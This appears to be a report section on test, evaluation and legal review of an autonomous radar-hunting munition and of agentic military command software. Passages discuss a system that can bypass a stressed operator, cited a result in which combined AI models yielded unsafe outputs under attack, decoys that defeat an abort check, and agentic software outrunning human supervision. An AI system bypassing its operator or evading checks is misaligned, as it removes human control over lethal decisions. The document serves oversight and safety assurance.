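The longest public list of hazards is in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study which the US Office of Naval Research funded. It collects 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. Each one is phrased as a question, and they are sorted into 13 groups, such as command and control, test adequacy, and the length and area of a mission. Buyers can turn the questions into contract requirements that testers can check, and commanders can use them as a checklist before an operation.

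Several questions apply well to the munition. One is whether an operator's choice of target expires during a long mission, so that somebody has to verify it again. Another is whether the system compares the conditions planners assumed with what it senses just before acting, and aborts if they differ. A requirement based on that second question might read: "The munition shall abort if its camera detects a building within 300 metres that is not on its map."

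The list has no priorities or pass marks, and "yes" isn't always the safe answer. One question is whether the system can detect that its operator is under too much stress and then make decisions that would normally need human oversight. A buyer who made that a requirement would be ordering a system that can bypass its operator. At ten seconds a question, the list would take 94 minutes, which is far too long when a radar has just appeared, so staff have to answer nearly all of it before launch.

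### From simulation to trials with an opposing team

Simulation is more useful for finding where the munition fails than for proving that it works. Engineers can run 100,000 simulated approaches with different weather, traffic and jamming, then use real flights to test the conditions that caused failures. They also need to repeat some simulated cases in the air to check the simulation. If it predicts 95% hits in a jammed valley and real flights achieve 80%, engineers should not trust its predictions for other jammed valleys.

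The next step is to connect the munition's real computer and sensors to simulated scenes, which exposes delays that a pure simulation leaves out. Flight tests then add heat, vibration and weak batteries, the kinds of problems soldiers had in the Mojave.

Trials with real users have to include more people than the operator. Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026) reports that Mitt Regan, a law professor at Georgetown, describes an AI-enabled weapon as a "sociotechnical system" in which people, machines and institutional rules interact to produce the outcome. If that is right, trials should also test the planning staff and its databases. Testers could slip in an outdated target file, like the one behind the strike on the Minab school, and record whether anyone notices. They should give the opposing team as much credit for luring the munition into a wrong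 attack as for escaping it.

Bakirtzis and colleagues propose expanding a system's approval in stages. In early-phase testing, engineers work with models and in the laboratory. In transitional testing, they operate the system in the real world under close control and look for situations in which it fails. In confirmatory testing, users operate it under monitoring, with no restrictions beyond those in its certificate. The certificate lists permitted combinations of use and context, which regulators can add or remove as they learn more.

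Their example is a delivery drone that must land on the spot if it loses its connection. This rarely happens in a suburb, but concrete buildings block the signal more often in a city, and the drone might land on a delivery robot. Regulators could permit suburban flights first, and city flights only once the drone can land on rooftops. Similarly, a military service might first permit the munition to attack pre-planned radar targets in the desert, then to search a remote valley, and to search an inhabited valley only if later trials supported it.

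Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this to drug approval, in which regulators permit a medicine for limited uses and widen them as they get more evidence. The comparison is weakest at the last stage, because doctors see most patients again, while an attack on a farm vehicle far behind the front may go unreported.

### A test plan for the radar-hunting munition

Suppose the commander has given these orders. At the known site, the munition attacks the radar. If the radar has gone, the munition waits until 03:50, requests instructions and aborts at 03:55 if nobody replies. Elsewhere, it may attack a radar in open country. If civilians are nearby, it must ask before attacking and abort if it gets no answer.

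On every flight, testers record any intended hits, correct aborts, unintended engagements and late requests for help. An intended hit destroys the radar within the limits the commander set. A correct abort breaks off an attack that the commander would not have wanted. A late request leaves the operator too little time to respond, which in the earlier time budgets meant less than 23 seconds at the known site and less than 38 seconds for an unplanned radar. Testers also count a missing request as late.

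The plan tests pre-planned and dynamic missions at two levels each of jamming, civilian density and target movement, which gives 16 combinations of 59 flights each. The table shows the deciding outcome for each combination and the point at which testers stop flying and fail the munition. The trial also ends if, in any combination, the munition attacks a mock civilian vehicle, a house or a dummy person.

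| Conditions | Planned: the radar at the known site | Dynamic: a radar nobody expected |
|---|---|---|
| **No jamming, few civilians, radar stays** | Intended hits: stop at the 12th miss | Intended hits: stop at the 12th miss |
| **No jamming, few civilians, radar leaves** | Late requests: stop at the 2nd | Correct aborts: stop at the 2nd failure |
| **No jamming, many civilians, radar stays** | Unintended engagements: stop at the 1st | Late requests: stop at the 2nd |
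| **No jamming, many civilians, radar leaves** | Correct aborts: stop at the 1st failure | Unintended engagements: stop at the 1st |
| **Jamming, few civilians, radar stays** | Intended hits: stop at the 23rd miss | Intended hits: stop at the 23rd miss |
| **Jamming, few civilians, radar leaves** | Correct aborts: stop at the 2nd failure | Correct aborts: stop at the 2nd failure |
| **Jamming, many civilians, radar stays** | Unintended engagements: stop at the 1st | Correct aborts: stop at the 1st failure |
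| **Jamming, many civilians, radar leaves** | Correct aborts: stop at the 1st failure | Unintended engagements: stop at the 1st |

The same radar can require opposite behaviour in pre-planned and dynamic targeting, for example when it is among civilians and there is jamming. If the radar is a planned target and hasn't moved, the commander still wants the munition to hit the known site, where planners have approved the risk. The danger is that a position error sends the munition into a neighbouring building. If the radar is unplanned, the munition must abort because it can't refer the decision to a person.

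If the flights are independent, 59 flights with no failures support a claim that the failure rate is below 5%, and 59 with one failure support a claim that it is below 8%. With up to 11 misses, the 59 flights support a claim that the hit rate is above 70%, and with up to 22, they support a rate above 50%. A real service would have to choose its own limits before the first flight.

The rules end testing early when the munition is bad. One that attacks the wrong object on 20% of flights will fail a crowded cell after five flights on average. Even a munition that makes an unintended engagement on 1% of flights has about a 55% chance of passing any one crowded cell but less than a 1% chance of passing all eight. A service that would accept a 1% rate therefore needs more flights and a rule that permits an occasional failure.

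A munition that always requested instructions in good time and never attacked would pass 12 of the 16 cells, failing only the four that count intended hits. The same version of the software therefore has to pass all 16. If engineers change the software after a failure, they restart testing with the new version, and the final report lists every failed attempt.

The whole plan needs 944 flights, or about 47 days at 20 flights a day. Afterwards the opposing team should get some days of free play, with no cells and no script. Testers should report those results separately.

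### Aborting when something looks unfamiliar

No plan covers every scene, so designers can give the munition the kind of check that Sikar and Garcez proposed, so that it aborts when a scene differs too much from its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for detecting such scenes and uses the example of a car that reads traffic signs to explain three ways an input can cause trouble.

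A car built for Europe might encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its intended conditions, or a European sign so rare that the training data hardly included it. It might also encounter a sign that was in the training data but that the model failed to learn. A check that only measures distance from the training data could catch the first two cases but may miss the third, because the sign resembles the training data. The munition could misidentify a common type of lorry in the same way.

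False alarms limit how sensitive the check can be. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 objects in a search area are unfamiliar, and the check flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It catches 40 unfamiliar objects, misses 10 and raises about 48 false alarms. Repeating the check makes a false alarm more likely. If the munition checks once a second during a one-minute approach, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, it has about a 45% chance of aborting a good attack. Designers could require three alarms in a row, but the munition flies another 56 metres between the first and the third.

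The check can't detect a change that doesn't alter the image, such as when friendly troops have just captured a radar. An enemy can also exploit it by building decoys that look familiar or by making real radars look strange. The check is still worth having because it can reveal a blurred camera or thicker fog than anyone planned for, and engineers can use its log to choose which scenes to add to the next trial.

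### The assurance case, and what agentic software does to it

An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that the munition makes unintended engagements on fewer than 5% of attacks in remote valleys. The evidence is 59 test flights with no unintended engagements. The argument explains why a commander can use those results to judge how the munition will behave in other valleys, for example because testers used many sites and the opposing team chose where to park its vehicles.

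The limits on use should follow from the claims that testing supports. If the munition passes every test of pre-planned targeting but fails when it searches for targets among civilians under jamming, commanders could still use it against the known site. They couldn't let it search inhabited areas where the enemy might jam it, which probably rules out all inhabited areas near the front.

This reasoning is weaker for the software that commanders use to plan and direct attacks. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised to test it rigorously. Such software is "agentic", meaning that it pursues a goal through many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) examines 240 testing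 practices from mostly American, British and NATO documents. It identifies eight assumptions behind those practices, all of which are less likely to hold for agentic software. Test results may therefore satisfy the rules without showing how the system will behave once fielded.

The munition uses ordinary machine learning and fixed rules, which the paper excludes, so the last column below extends the paper's argument to a weapon.

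| Established tests assume that... | Agentic command software | What testers may still be able to show | The munition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each** | Invents new sequences of actions | It stays within a narrow mission, and each step is acceptable as well as the result | Partly breaks: few actions, but endless scenes |
| **They know the inputs** | Decides which sources to consult | Which source lay behind each output | Holds for the sensors, not for what they detect |
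| **Connections are fixed** | Gains tools and data after approval | Rules block forbidden actions before they happen | Holds unless it joins a network |
| **Repeated trials are comparable** | Lets small early differences alter every later step | How much runs normally vary | Mostly holds |
| **Results stay valid until a declared change** | Changes as its memory grows | Behaviour has moved away from a frozen copy | Holds between updates, unless the enemy changes |
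| **The objective is fixed** | Reorders priorities as events unfold | What caused a change and whether it was justified | Holds, though the commander's purpose may change |
| **Tests of parts predict the whole** | Combines sound outputs that contradict each other | How errors spread through the assembled system | Partly breaks, more so in a swarm |
| **A person can supervise** | Works too fast and too opaquely | Not assessed in the paper | Breaks when time is short or the link fails |

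In one of the paper's scenarios, software that allocates forces proposes moving a maintenance unit and, separately, moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "unit transfers" and might check only the harmless maintenance move. In another scenario, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound by itself, but the plans assume that the same forces are in different places.

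Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can't support a broad claim that such a system works, but may be able to support ten narrower claims, which cover the first seven assumptions. Supporting those claims depends on methods that are often new and that nobody has validated in military command. The paper infers the problems from how agentic systems work, without testing for any of them. Some evidence from elsewhere is consistent with that inference. In one experiment the paper cites, attackers got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two AI models that each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

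Growing memory, new connections and shifting objectives are therefore mainly problems for command software, but the endless variety of scenes and the difficulty of supervision also affect the munition. If an agent nominates the radar at the village and the munition attacks it, the assurance case has to cover both the agent and the munition, including the sources that the agent could have consulted but did not.

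### Legal reviews and the proposals to speed them up

A legal weapons review has a narrower scope than the test plan. Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by two US Army lawyers, lists the three main questions in American reviews: whether the weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a prohibited category. A munition that homes in on enemy radars would probably pass on all three but could still hit the house in the village. Reviewers can restrict how a weapon is used, but they need the testers' results to decide which restrictions to set.

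Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the protocol's parties to review new weapons. The United States isn't a party, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, according to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026). Wood and Hamilton add that the legal review, the senior review under the Pentagon's directive, and testing are separate processes that draw on the same evidence. For software that learns from data, collecting that evidence can take longer than producing the next version. A review that starts only when the weapon is ready may also find a fault after engineers have already built several versions on top of it.

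Wood and Hamilton want armed forces to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, which could choose when to consult them. An adviser might notice in the first month, when the problem is still easy to correct, that the munition doesn't save the image on which it based an attack. But a company can ignore advice it asked for voluntarily. Advisers who have helped to shape a design for two years may also find it hard to reject, so somebody else should sign the review.

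The Army lawyers would move some reviews closer to the fighting. One office in the Army's legal headquarters now handles most of them, an arrangement the lawyers call a "single point of failure". They suggest that unit lawyers write preliminary reviews, that commanders in a theatre of war approve changes to a weapon once headquarters has reviewed its basic design, and that a special board handle urgent cases. Letting theatre commanders approve changes would save the most time, but it gives the decision to the commander who wants the weapon. It also depends on the commander's lawyers being able to judge a retrained model, and one of the 565 questions is whether a commander's legal staff understand the technology well enough.

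### When an update voids earlier evidence

The Army lawyers describe a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognize them. Engineers can retrain the software within hours. Under Army rules, a modification voids the legal opinion if it substantially changes the weapon's intended use or expected effects. Retraining the software to recognize tanks with tyres arguably doesn't substantially change either, so the legal opinion could remain valid. But the error rates measured before the update no longer apply, because the new model may also mistake a lorry carrying tyres for a tank.

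Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it*, a barrister's advice to arms makers, argues that a weapon may also become legally new when forces use it in a different environment or against different targets, even with the same software. If a force moves the munition from the desert to a farming region, its flight results are still accurate for the desert but don't show how it will perform in the new region.

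How much to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | Evidence that survives | What testers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| **Better cooling** | Recognition results | Flights in heat |
| **A new signal in the library** | Camera and navigation results | Trials with the new signal and with civilian radars that resemble it |
| **A retrained camera model** | Navigation and link results | Recorded scenes, then flights in the cells that use the camera |
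| **The same software in a new region** | Results from similar terrain | Local scenes, civilian traffic and the legal restrictions |

Engineers can do a quick first check by running 10,000 recorded scenes through the old and new versions of the software and examining only those where the two disagree. If there are 100, officers can judge them all in an afternoon. Suppose the new version is right in 70 and the old one in the other 30. Despite the overall improvement, the service should reject the new version if it attacks a bus in five of those 30.

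Small changes can also add up. If each weekly update alters 1% of the munition's decisions, each comparison with the previous week will show little change, yet after 20 weeks nearly a fifth of the decisions may differ from those of the version that passed the test flights. Testers should therefore compare each update with that version as well. Richard and colleagues describe using a frozen copy of command software in a similar way. They also mention that regulators of medical devices already use plans that approve a limited range of future changes in advance. A service could use such a plan to let engineers add radar signals, but require new flights for any change to the camera model or the attack threshold.

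Evidence should expire even if the software stays the same, because the enemy will change. The service might set an expiry date for the approval, plus events that end it sooner, such as the appearance of a new type of decoy. Results from the field can also trigger a retest. For example, if trials show a 2% rate of late requests and the first 50 missions include five, the chance of seeing that many or more would be only about 0.3% if the true rate were still 2%. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether somebody has written down the conditions for retesting and given them to the end user, who will probably be the first to see them occur.

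### Who should judge the result

Usually, the state sets a requirement, the manufacturer builds to it and the state reviews the product, as Pump Court Chambers' *The state operates it is not a shield* describes. When the software learns, the company holds much of the evidence. The same chambers advise developers that reviewers can't do their job without the company's training data decisions and test results, so whoever curates that evidence well determines how quickly the review proceeds. This is good commercial advice, but it also gives the state a good reason not to rely on evidence the company has selected.

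The developer is still the right party to test the munition against developer intent, since its engineers know the specification and can correct faults quickly. The service that will use the munition should supply the officers who define user intent and set the tolerable error rates. But the service wants the munition, and may be fighting a war without it, so it shouldn't judge the decisive trials.

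An independent tester should run those tests, using scenes the developer has never seen. Hodge and colleagues likewise require independent testers to verify a model before deployment. The Pentagon's operational test office would normally do this, but it lost most of its civilian staff in 2025. Stumborg and colleagues suggest witnesses from outside the department, such as a product-safety laboratory or testers from another federal agency. An outsider may not know what a competent air-defence crew would do, but could at least confirm that nobody changed the pass mark or left out a failed attempt.

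The independent tester would report which claims the evidence supports, and senior officials would decide whether that is good enough for the war they expect. They may have reasons to field a munition that has failed a cell of the test matrix. If they field it, they should record who accepted the risk, for which missions, and the date the permission ends.
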